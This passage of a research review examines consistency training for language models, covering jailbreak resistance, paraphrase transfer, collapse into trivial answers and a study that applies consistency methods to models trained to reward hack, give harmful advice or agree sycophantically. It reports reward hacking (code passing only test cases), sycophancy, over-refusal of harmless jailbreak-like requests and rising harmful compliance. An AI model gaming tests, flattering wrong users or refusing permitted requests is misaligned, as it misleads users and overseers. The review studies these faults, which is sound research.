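| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 3.5 |

Activation-level training did about as well as output-level training at resisting wrong suggestions in prompts for the four Gemma models. A consistency signal can therefore work without any training on answers. Activation-level training was much weaker against jailbreaks, but it had fewer side effects. DPO blocked jailbreaks about as well as output-level training or better. Before training, Gemini answered 98.1% of a set of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. It answered 95.2% after activation-level training, 73.1% after output-level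 training and 63.8% after DPO.

The researchers also combined the two methods on Gemini. Jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time with the combination and 5.7% with output-level training alone, averaged over two tests, so adding the consistency signal brought no benefit. They suspect that the output-level loss dominated the updates and that a better balance might improve the result.

The source of the training answers can matter a good deal. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to resist wrong suggestions, using answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Using Gemini's own answers lowered it only to 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiments, answers from a recent predecessor worked about as well as the model's own.

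*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other kinds of added text and two more internal targets, one of them the model's attention patterns (how much weight it gives to each earlier word). Training on either new target made models better at resisting wrong suggestions than output-level training did. But Gemma models can write distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers, and all three internal methods made these replies more frequent, while output-level training almost eliminated them.

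These methods do not transfer directly to rewording. Neither of two rewordings is an obvious source for the target answer, as the prompt without the remark is when the other prompt adds a misleading one. Activation-level training also depends on text that the two prompts share. Irpan and colleagues found it unstable unless they compared only the activations on the prompts' common ending. For "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" and "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?", that ending is just "to the Sun?".

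## Do the gains carry over to wordings and tasks not seen in training?

A model trained on five wordings of the question about the Earth's orbit may answer all five consistently and still say July to a sixth. Most of what users type will not be in the training data, so consistency training is only useful if its effects carry over. A test can differ from the training data in five ways:

| What is new in the test | Example, after training on paraphrases of "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" |
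|---|---|
| The rewording | Another paraphrase of the same question |
| The question | "When is the Moon farthest from the Earth?", paraphrased in the same way |
| The kind of rewording | The original question with typing errors |
| The task | Reworded requests to summarise an article |
| The writer | Wordings that real users have typed |

The tests get roughly harder from top to bottom, but a study can combine them in any way. For example, it can use entirely new tasks and still have the same language model reword both the training and test prompts.

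### One paraphraser for training and testing

Using the same paraphraser for training and testing can inflate the results because language models reword text in characteristic ways. For Chain of Guidance, Raj and colleagues had GPT-4 follow four rules: use synonyms, change word forms, restructure the sentence, or change the conjunctions. They used the same prompt to make the training and test rewordings. A model fine-tuned on thousands of these examples may learn to handle these four patterns in particular, and so do better on the test than with people, who also leave out words, misspell them and add greetings.

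The choice of paraphraser also affects how hard the test is, because a model can look consistent on near-copies of a question without any training. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' rewordings of TruthfulQA questions. On its measure of diversity, 55% of DeepSeek-V3's rewordings scored above 0.9, but only 5% of Qwen3 8B's did, because Qwen3 mostly produced near-copies.

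### Chain of Guidance

Chain of Guidance produces the training answers in three steps. GPT-4 first answers each wording of a question separately, then shortens each answer to one or two words. Finally, for each wording, it picks the answer that seems most correct from a list of the different short answers plus the known correct answer to the original question. Because the list includes the correct answer, this is close to correct-answer anchoring, although GPT-4 can still pick a wrong option.

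Raj and colleagues built two training sets. The small one uses 90% of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and the large one adds 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, CommonsenseQA and AmbigQA. Generating the data cost $7 for the small set and $136 for the large one. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on a rented graphics processor cost between $0.51 and $17.

They trained each model in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves them fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources. The table shows consistency on held-out questions from the same datasets, measured by the entailment classifier described earlier.

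| Training | Llama 2 7B, small set | Llama 3 8B, small set | Llama 2 7B, large set | Llama 3 8B, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| LoRA, without Chain of Guidance | 0.232 | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| LoRA, with Chain of Guidance | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| Full fine-tuning, without | 0.388 | 0.501 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| Full fine-tuning, with | 0.421 | 0.531 | 0.374 | 0.365 |

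The paper's abstract describes the fine-tuned models as more than twice as consistent as the originals. That is true of Llama 3 on the small set (0.531 compared with 0.216), but full fine-tuning without Chain of Guidance reached 0.501. Chain of Guidance added about 0.03 in seven of the eight comparisons. The eighth gain, 0.069 for Llama 3 with LoRA on the large set, is doubtful because its baseline figures match those for the small set on all three consistency measures, which suggests a copying error.

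Raj and colleagues took the models trained only on TruthfulQA and tested them on questions from the other three datasets. The fully fine-tuned models were markedly more consistent than the originals on these questions too. With LoRA, Llama 3 improved slightly and Llama 2 got slightly worse. All of these questions call for short answers, and GPT-4 had reworded them with the same four rules, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of rewording.

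Although LoRA's gains hardly carried over, Raj and colleagues recommend it in practice because full fine-tuning needs more computing resources and damaged the models' general abilities more.

They also tested Llama 3 with LoRA on five adversarial versions of each TruthfulQA test question. Chain of Guidance slightly raised two of the consistency measures but lowered entailment, the measure that had matched human judgement best, from the untrained model's 0.375 to 0.371 with the small set and 0.367 with the large one. The adversarial versions may not have been a harder test, because the untrained model was more consistent on them than on ordinary paraphrases (0.375 against 0.216).

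On long answers to questions from ELI5, entailment rose from 0.084 to 0.134 with the small set and 0.140 with the large one. These scores are all very low, partly because the measure handles long texts badly. Raj and colleagues show an answer that scored low even though it means essentially the same as the reference. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, judged consistency on ELI5 fell from 62.8% to 45.7% after training directly on long answers.

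Chain of Guidance uses supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. The model learns to imitate the answers GPT-4 picked and isn't trained on the options GPT-4 didn't pick. Raj and colleagues suggest that future work try RLHF and DPO on much larger datasets, perhaps with a loss designed for consistency.

### Rewordings chosen to expose errors

Yu and colleagues trained a model, Hallucination-R1, to write difficult rewordings, starting from Qwen2.5 3B and using GRPO in two stages. The first stage rewards rewordings that keep the question's meaning, according to DeepSeek-V3, and differ from the other rewordings in the group. The second stage uses questions that another copy of Qwen2.5 3B answers correctly, and rewards a rewording only if it keeps the meaning and makes that copy answer wrongly.

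Hallucination-R1's rewordings also caused errors in models not used in its training. When Llama 3.1 8B had answered a TruthfulQA question correctly, a single rewording by Hallucination-R1 led to a wrong answer 55% of the time, compared with 34% for a rewording by the untrained Qwen2.5 3B. For GPT-5, a single rewording led to a wrong answer 6% of the time, and at least one of five rewordings did so 15% of the time.

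These rates may be too high. Changing a question's meaning is an easy way to get a wrong answer, and a rewording that does this earns the full reward if DeepSeek-V3 doesn't detect the change. DeepSeek-V3 also judged rewordings in training, so Hallucination-R1 may have learned to make changes that DeepSeek-V3 tends to miss. Yu and colleagues did some additional validation but acknowledge that some of the judge's errors may remain.

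Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on Hallucination-R1's rewordings of SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They tested it on SimpleQuestions and PopQA, another factual dataset, using rewordings by four models. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly under every wording and under at least one, before and after fine-tuning.

| Test rewordings by | SimpleQuestions, every wording | SimpleQuestions, at least one | PopQA, every wording | PopQA, at least one |
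|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3 → 18.7 | 41.2 → 35.9 | 7.9 → 11.1 | 26.2 → 24.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.8 → 19.1 | 40.8 → 35.9 | 9.2 → 12.9 | 24.5 → 23.0 |

The fine-tuned model's gain on SimpleQuestions was larger with rewordings by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 32B than with those by Hallucination-R1 (first row). If the model had merely learned Hallucination-R1's phrasing patterns, it would have improved most on Hallucination-R1's rewordings. This is the most direct evidence that using one paraphraser for training and testing need not inflate results much, at least when its rewordings are varied.

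Changing the dataset mattered more. The gain in questions answered correctly under every wording was 8 to 13 points on SimpleQuestions but only 3 to 5 on PopQA, although both ask for short facts. The share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording fell on both datasets, so the model lost some answers it could previously give.

The study compares the fine-tuned model only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show whether difficult rewordings make better training data than ordinary ones.

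### Majority labels on new datasets and templates

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (October 2025) tests transfer more broadly. The first part of its loss trains the model to give the majority answer under every wording of a prompt. For example, if five wordings produce the answers A, A, A, B, and C, the model is trained to answer A under all five.

The second part, the alignment loss, adjusts the model's output probabilities. It selects the wordings under which the model chose A most confidently, measured by the gap in log-probability between A and the next-best answer. It averages the probabilities under those wordings and pulls the probabilities under the other wordings towards that average, more strongly the further they lag behind. Another term draws the probabilities under the confident wordings closer to each other.

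The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B with LoRA on 11 classification datasets, each with 4 to 15 templates from PromptSource. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, average pairwise agreement rose by 11.62 percentage points, from 66.9% to 78.5%. The F1 score, a measure of correctness that balances false alarms against misses, rose by 8.94 points. Training on majority labels alone raised agreement by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36, so the alignment loss did not improve average agreement but may have slightly improved correctness. Training Llama 3.2 3B with the full method raised agreement by 14.21 points.

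In the transfer test, Qwen was trained on each of eight datasets separately and tested each time on the ten others, giving 80 pairs. Agreement rose by 7.49 points on average, about two thirds of the gain when training and testing used the same dataset. It rose in 64 pairs and fell in 16, with at least one drop for each training dataset. Training on StoryCloze, in which the model chooses the ending of a short story, lowered agreement on three of the ten test datasets.

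A drop in agreement does not always mean the model got worse. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the untrained model had 85% agreement but an F1 score of only 11. It was probably giving nearly the same answer to every question, and a model that starts to tell the questions apart can easily become less consistent. F1 rose in 74 of the 80 pairs, while agreement rose in 64.

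However, the test design favours transfer. The researchers did not train on the three datasets where the method had worked worst, and six of the 80 pairs only switch between rounds of the same benchmark, ANLI. They also compared the results only with the untrained model. Gains from ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets might have carried over too, since such fine-tuning accounted for more than half of the gain in consistency alignment.

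In a separate test of unseen templates, the researchers trained on the first five or ten of ANLI's 15 templates and tested on the last five. On RTE, a similar dataset with ten templates, they trained on five and tested on the other five. Agreement on the held-out templates generally rose with the number of training templates, although one round of ANLI did slightly worse with ten. The paper also cites the further gains from training on all 15 templates as evidence that the gains carry over, but those 15 include the five used for testing.

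After training, the model's internal states just before the answer were also more similar across wordings of the same question. The average similarity rose on 10 of the 11 datasets, though only by 0.04 on a scale whose maximum is 1. On RTE, the states for questions with different correct labels moved slightly further apart, so training had not simply made all the states more similar.

### A better-designed test, with robots

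*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (October 2026) has the most careful design of these studies, although it concerns robot control in a simulator. It tests a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on ten tasks, each with one fixed instruction. The model succeeded in 85.6% of trials with those exact instructions, but in only 47.6% with paraphrases.

The researchers trained it further on the same demonstrations with 210 paraphrased instructions. To account for the effect of longer training, they also trained a *matched control* on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, but with only the original instructions. Each figure below is the percentage of successes in 250 trials.

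| Model | Original instruction | Paraphrases used in training | Withheld phrasings | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Matched control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | – |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

The withheld phrasings differ in style from the training phrasings, with polite forms and filler words. Training on paraphrases raised success on them to 83.6%, while the control stayed at 56.4%. A second training run gave a similar result. The withheld phrasings are easier than the others, since the original model also did ten points better on them, but the comparison with the control allows for that.

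The gains also partly carried over to a kind of rewording that was absent from training. Typing errors and unusual capitals lowered the original model's score by 28.8 points, compared with 6.8 after training on clean paraphrases. The remaining loss was the largest for any type of rewording, though it was not statistically significant after correction for testing five types.

The last column of the table shows whether the model became consistent by ignoring its instructions, since a robot that ignores them will act the same way however they are worded. The researchers gave the model the instruction for a different task while still scoring it on the original one. It succeeded in only 2.8% of trials, so it was still following the instruction. They repeated the experiment on a set of tasks that share one scene, where the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. The drop in success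 from paraphrasing shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control still lost 43.6 points. The model never succeeded at the original task when given the wrong instruction.

A similar check would be useful for chatbots. A tester could ask when the Earth is *farthest* from the Sun and see whether a model trained on the original question still answers January.

The study has two main weaknesses as evidence about chatbots. First, its robot model was fine-tuned on one sentence per task, which is an extreme case, whereas a chatbot has seen many phrasings of most requests. Second, language models wrote and checked all the phrasings, including the withheld ones. One of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases the language model had approved changed the task. Excluding them left every estimated drop in performance within its original margin of error, but they made up about a third of the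 paraphrases, far more than the 5 to 7% of inaccurate rewordings that Zhao and colleagues found in their data.

The successful model learned from paraphrases as ordinary examples. Its success is evidence that training on varied wordings can transfer, but it doesn't show that a consistency signal is needed.

### Transfer with other training signals

Tests of consistency losses give mixed results. PPCL's divergence penalty made outputs more similar on the training tasks but brought no clear benefit on unseen ones. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with summaries. Its loss splits summaries of the original and altered versions of an article into segments, matches the segments, and gives more weight to pairs that differ most in meaning. A summary can get one name or conclusion wrong while staying much the same overall, and a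 loss averaged over the whole text may barely change when this happens.

In one study, BART-base, a small older model, was trained on news articles and tested on biomedical papers altered with typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases. The difference in meaning between summaries of the original and altered texts averaged 0.19 with the study's method, compared with 0.33 and 0.63 for two earlier robustness methods (lower is better). The study did not compare its method with ordinary fine-tuning, and it altered the text to be summarised, not the request.

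Jiang and Zhai's models, trained with reinforcement learning, became more consistent on logical relations kept out of training, but almost all of the gain came from rewarding correct answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* reports that training with its agreement reward on either of two long-answer datasets also improved consistency on the other and kept accuracy close to the untrained model's. However, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the rewordings for both datasets.

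The main evidence for preference pairs built from rewordings still comes from consistency alignment, which was tested on new tasks. But language models reworded the instructions for both training and testing because, according to Zhao and colleagues, no large collection of instructions reworded by people was available.

The table lists the most demanding transfer test in each study. "Supervised" means training on given or selected answers without ranking them.

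| Study | Training signal | Most demanding transfer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Supervised, answers picked by GPT-4 | New question datasets, same paraphraser | Marked gain with full fine-tuning, little or none with LoRA |
| Yu and colleagues | Supervised, error-exposing rewordings | New question dataset, other paraphrasers | 3 to 5 points more questions right under every wording |
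| *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* | Supervised, paraphrased instructions | New kind of rewording, same tasks | Cost of typing errors and capitals fell from 28.8 to 6.8 points |
| *Flip-Flop Consistency* | Majority labels and alignment loss | New datasets, some with different tasks | Agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Divergence penalty (PPCL) | New tasks | No clear gain over many wordings alone |
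| Li and colleagues | Segment-level consistency loss | New summarisation datasets | More stable than two earlier methods |
| *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* | Reinforcement learning, agreement reward | New long-answer dataset, same paraphraser | Consistency rose, accuracy roughly unchanged |
| Jiang and Zhai | Reinforcement learning, correctness with agreement bonus | New logical relations | Large gain, almost all from the correctness reward |
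| Zhao and colleagues | Preference pairs | New tasks, instructions reworded by GPT-4 | Ranking stage added 3.4 points of consistency |

No study seems to have trained a language model on preference pairs built from rewordings and then tested it on a kind of rewording not seen in training, such as typing errors or sentence fragments. The closest evidence is the regularised reward model, which was trained on paraphrases and also became more stable under other alterations. But that model only scores answers, and nobody measured whether a chatbot trained with it answered reworded prompts more consistently.

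None of the studies in the table tested a model on different wordings that real users typed for the same request.

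## What can go wrong when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A model that answers "1" to every prompt is perfectly consistent, with a pairwise agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0 on any paraphrase group. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, described this trivial solution when they trained models to agree across prompt templates without using any correct answers. An agreement reward does not penalize this solution, because it is based only on answers to prompts with the same meaning.

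### How models reach the trivial solution

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems. The model answered each problem 32 times, with the problem worded the same way each time, and earned a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the most common one. Accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled at first, about as quickly as it did in training with correct answers. Accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, and the reward then rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model was answering prompts with a few incoherent fragments and the number 1.

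A model can also keep reasoning sensibly and change only the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained on majority votes correctly works out that 109 + 33 = 142 and then answers 0.

Rewording questions makes the trivial solution harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' methods, a language model rewords each question, the model in training answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version is treated as the correct answer to the other. Training with this method stayed stable on MATH, a set of 7,500 problems, where training with votes on a single wording had collapsed. But it also collapsed on a set of 14,000 competition problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest the results may differ because MATH questions allow more varied rewordings. Difficulty may also matter, since Shafayat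 and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes over the easiest third of their problems. They suspect that when problems are hard, a model learns to agree with itself more easily than it learns to solve them.

### What rules it out

The most direct safeguard is to reward correctness as well, but this can fail if agreement counts for too much. Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question with A, A, A, A and B, and B is correct. Each A matches three of the other four answers, so if agreement and correctness count equally, each A scores 3/4 and B scores 1. If agreement counts twice as much, each A scores 1.5 and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Rewarding correctness also requires an answer key, which disputed questions don't have.

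Developers can instead penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If the starting model gives an answer with probability p₀, the penalty for always giving that answer is β log(1/p₀), counting only the final answer. For an answer that the starting model gave once in a million times, the penalty is 1.4 with β = 0.1, which exceeds the largest possible agreement reward of 1. With β = 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues used, it is only 0.014, so their model's collapse is unsurprising. But even the stronger penalty hardly protects against errors the model already favours. If the starting model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, the penalty for always giving it is just 0.02.

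Zhou and colleagues limited the change by using LoRA instead. This made collapse less likely, but on some datasets the model still eventually collapsed. They therefore monitored Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, and kept the version of the model from just before kappa began its final decline. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and agrees with itself 90% of the time. If it says yes to half of the questions, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.8. If it says yes to 95% of them, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is slightly negative. With these precautions, training improved the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points.

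Kappa can be misleading when one answer really is correct almost every time. *Flip-Flop Consistency* omits kappa for a related reason and reports F1, a measure of correctness, alongside raw agreement.

Prompts that differ in meaning also expose a model that gives the same answer to everything, as in Contrast Instructions and the robot study's test with the wrong instruction. But they don't expose every error. A model that confuses the nearest and farthest points of the Earth's orbit could answer July to every wording of "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" and January to every wording of "When is it farthest away?" Its answers would be consistent and would differ between the two questions, but they would all be wrong.

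### Agreement training on models with a known fault

A model can also avoid the trivial solution and become more consistent in some bad habit. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They describe consistency training with a general objective:

loss = average of d( f(prompt, version 1), f(prompt, version 2) )

The two versions can be different wordings, different answer formats or two samples. The function f stands for whatever should match, such as the answers or the hidden states, and d measures how far apart they are. This loss does not depend on whether the matching behaviour is good.

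They tested seven methods, though the first five train on selected or revised answers instead of minimising this loss directly:

| Method | Training target |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers produced by different sampling procedures, as judged by a separate ranking model |
| Multi-view | The ordinary answer, if it matches the answer given step by step or in a structured format |
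| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft |
| Self-rewarding | The model's answer, preceded by its own score for it |
| Output-level | The output for a prompt without a misleading addition |
| Activation-level | The hidden states for a prompt without a misleading addition |

None of the methods uses plain rewordings, so the study is indirect evidence about them.

Africa and Mani first fine-tuned seven open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults. *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in a test, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example, in this case risky financial advice. The third is a *spurious correlation*, in which the model rates restaurant reviews as positive because they mention the ambience. The fourth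 is *sycophancy*, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. To produce it, the researchers trained models on about 20 examples in which the user correctly answered an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed the answer. They then tested the models with users' wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6).

They next applied each consistency method to the faulty models and measured the fault again. They did 602 runs in total, using five random seeds for models of up to 20 billion parameters and one for the 70-billion-parameter models. The last three columns give the average change in percentage points for the smaller models.

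| Fault | Rate before (%) | Runs in which it fell (%) | First five methods | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | 63 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | 72 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | 50 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | 25 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, for example, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

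The large effects of output-level and activation-level training may come from damage to the models. After these methods, the models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, compared with 52 to 53% after the other five methods. A model that has lost most of its abilities will also be worse at exploiting tests. Such damage isn't inevitable, since output-level training hardly lowered Gemini's accuracy on plain questions in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues.

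The first five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by 16.0 points in the base version and 14.9 in the instruction-tuned one. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with preventing the rise in sycophancy, but the two versions also differ in their supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

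#### When does agreement amplify a fault?

Africa and Mani propose that agreement training strengthens faults that persist when the prompt or sampling changes, and weakens those that don't. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. As evidence, they report that the answers of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But a fault could look different in the two models and still persist within each when the prompt or sampling changes.

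Some of their other results fit the account poorly. They define emergent misalignment as coherent, broad misbehaviour, so under this account it should have grown, but it fell in most runs. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. They suggest that larger models exploit tests more coherently, which would make this increase consistent with the account, but they did not measure this.

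They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies a fault if it is more common among higher-scoring answers, and suppresses it if it is less common among them. In practice, the share of faulty answers mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. Choosing from more candidates also did not reliably help. With self-rewarding, reward hacking fell most when there was only one candidate and therefore no selection.

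As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned faulty models on the models' own answers, using a single answer per prompt with no comparison or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, similar to the drops with several of the consistency methods. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points), whereas four of the five selection and revision methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. So training on the model's own answers probably accounts for much of the improvement from the consistency methods, and selection or revision may contribute to the rise in sycophancy. The second conclusion is less certain because the control always used the model's most probable words, while most of the other methods sampled at random.

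The rise in sycophancy after output-level and activation-level training seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found that both methods made models better at resisting wrong suggestions. Africa and Mani reply that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own example, in which the target prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no opinion to agree with. The loss of general ability could be another cause of the rise.

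The account suggests that agreement training should help most with faults that appear under a minority of wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 2 + 5 = 7 when the question contained "correct" but not when it contained "true". A majority vote would remove that error if most wordings got the right answer. A fault that appears under every wording would remain, and the model would still score perfectly for consistency.

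### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

Majority anchoring can train a model to give up its only correct answer, as in the earlier example where B was correct and A more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. Voting at the time of answering can also hurt accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* predicted how often this would happen on hard science problems and confirmed the rate on 151 held-out problems.

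Training also removes a warning sign. When Llama 2 answered January to one wording of a question and July to another, a user who tried both wordings could see that something was wrong. If training had made it answer July both times, asking again would only have increased the user's confidence.

The main reply is that errors on single questions need not ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the majority votes have a shared component across a whole batch of questions. If they don't, they should partly cancel out when the model updates its weights. This may explain why Shafayat and colleagues' model learned about as much from votes as from correct answers on two of their three training sets. The argument is less reassuring for popular misconceptions, which may well push the model in a shared direction, and it does not help a user who asks a question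 the model now gets wrong.

Developers can also make the votes safer. Shafayat and colleagues collected the votes once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed, which made training much more stable with similar results. They could also stop training near peak accuracy by checking the model on a labelled 1% of the problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. Developers can also reward rare answers with a bonus. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a fixed bonus prevents collapse if it is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but not after. Without labelled answers, developers using these methods still can't tell which majority is right.

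### Lost sensitivity to changes in meaning

A model trained to ignore small changes in a prompt may also ignore changes that should affect its answer. Africa and Mani's training data show how this could happen. In one pair, the first prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the second adds that the user will take significant risks for potentially higher returns. Output-level training teaches the model to answer both the same way. The researchers treat the addition as a cue for bad advice, but a financial adviser would normally take a client's attitude to risk into account.

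Prabhune and colleagues favour consistency but accept that some answers should vary. A tutor should adapt to what a student knows, and medical advice may depend on age, other illnesses or pregnancy. The researchers argue for invariance where everyone is entitled to the same information, such as company policy for new employees, warranty coverage for customers, financial disclosures and insurance terms. In these cases, the answer should not depend on how someone phrases the question. Inconsistent answers can also create legal risk, and the researchers cite a tribunal in British Columbia that found a company liable for a chatbot's misstatement.

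This is a strong case for ignoring differences in wording, but not differences in facts. Two customers who ask about the same warranty should learn the same terms, but if one bought the product last month and the other five years ago, only one may still be covered. Prabhune and colleagues make a similar distinction, allowing answers to differ only when the user has given a legitimate reason. Developers still have to apply that rule to each pair of prompts, and if they wrongly treat two prompts as equivalent, they train the model to overlook a relevant fact.

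There is little direct evidence on how often agreement training causes this loss. Training on varied wordings need not cause it, since the robot trained on paraphrases still followed its instructions when they changed. However, that robot learned from correct demonstrations, without a reward for agreement. Reward models may be a weak safeguard, because the ones Shen and colleagues tested did little better than chance at matching similar prompts with their proper answers.

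### Lost skill and variety

Training for consistency can damage unrelated abilities, as the drop in GSM8K scores after Chain of Guidance training showed. Testing whether agreement itself is responsible requires a comparison with training on correct answers, which Zhang and colleagues provide for three models trained on MATH. The table gives scores for following instructions (IFEval), then for general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro).

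| Model | Before | Correct-answer reward | Agreement across two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.9 / 52.9 | 52.8 / 57.1 | 55.8 / 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.4 / 47.2 | 47.8 / 54.0 | 50.4 / 53.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.3 / 31.1 | 47.5 / 34.3 | 48.9 / 33.8 |

Llama became much worse at following instructions, but the drop was slightly larger when it was rewarded for correct answers than for agreement, so the likely cause is training only on mathematics. The two Qwen models improved on both tests. After training on the competition problems, where agreement training was unstable, the Qwen models gained less on MMLU-Pro from agreement than from correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter model, for example, reached 55.4 with agreement and 60.3 with correct answers.

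Loss of variety follows directly from the objective. If a user asks for a title in five different ways, an agreement reward favours five similar titles, although five different ones would be more useful. Nobody seems to have measured how much creative variety a model loses under this reward. Developers could apply it only to questions with one correct answer, but a model trained this way on facts may still give less varied answers to other requests.

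The variety of a model's answers can also be a poor guide to what it has learned. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Llama models gave more varied answers than Qwen models throughout training, yet improved less on new problems. The models that improved were the ones whose reasoning supported their final answers.

### What to report beside consistency

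An evaluation can detect most of these problems with four further checks, each made before and after training.

Evaluations should report the model's average accuracy over all wordings, the share of questions it gets right under every wording, and the share it gets right under at least one. If consistency rises while the share it gets right under at least one wording falls, training has probably removed some correct answers that the model gave under only a minority of wordings.

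*Contrast prompts* should change one relevant fact and keep the other wording the same, such as by replacing "closest" with "farthest" or changing a purchase date. The evaluation should check that each answer is correct, because two different answers can both be wrong. It should also include irrelevant changes, or a model that changes its answer after every edit would pass.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A simple check for paraphrase groups is how often the model is right when all its answers to a question agree. Suppose that before training its answers agree on 40 of 100 questions, and it is right on 38 of those. After training they agree on 90, and it is right on 63. The accuracy of unanimous answers has fallen from 95% to 70%, so agreement is now a much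 weaker sign of correctness.

*Unrelated skills* should include following instructions, general knowledge, open-ended writing and safety. On a test of harmful requests, Africa and Mani's models scored 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards, where higher scores mean more harmful compliance. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the original fault had become rarer. In one passage of their appendix, they treat this rise as an improvement in safety, apparently by mistake. They recommend repeating safety tests after consistency training, using a model of the size developers intend to release, because the effect on reward hacking reversed in the largest models.
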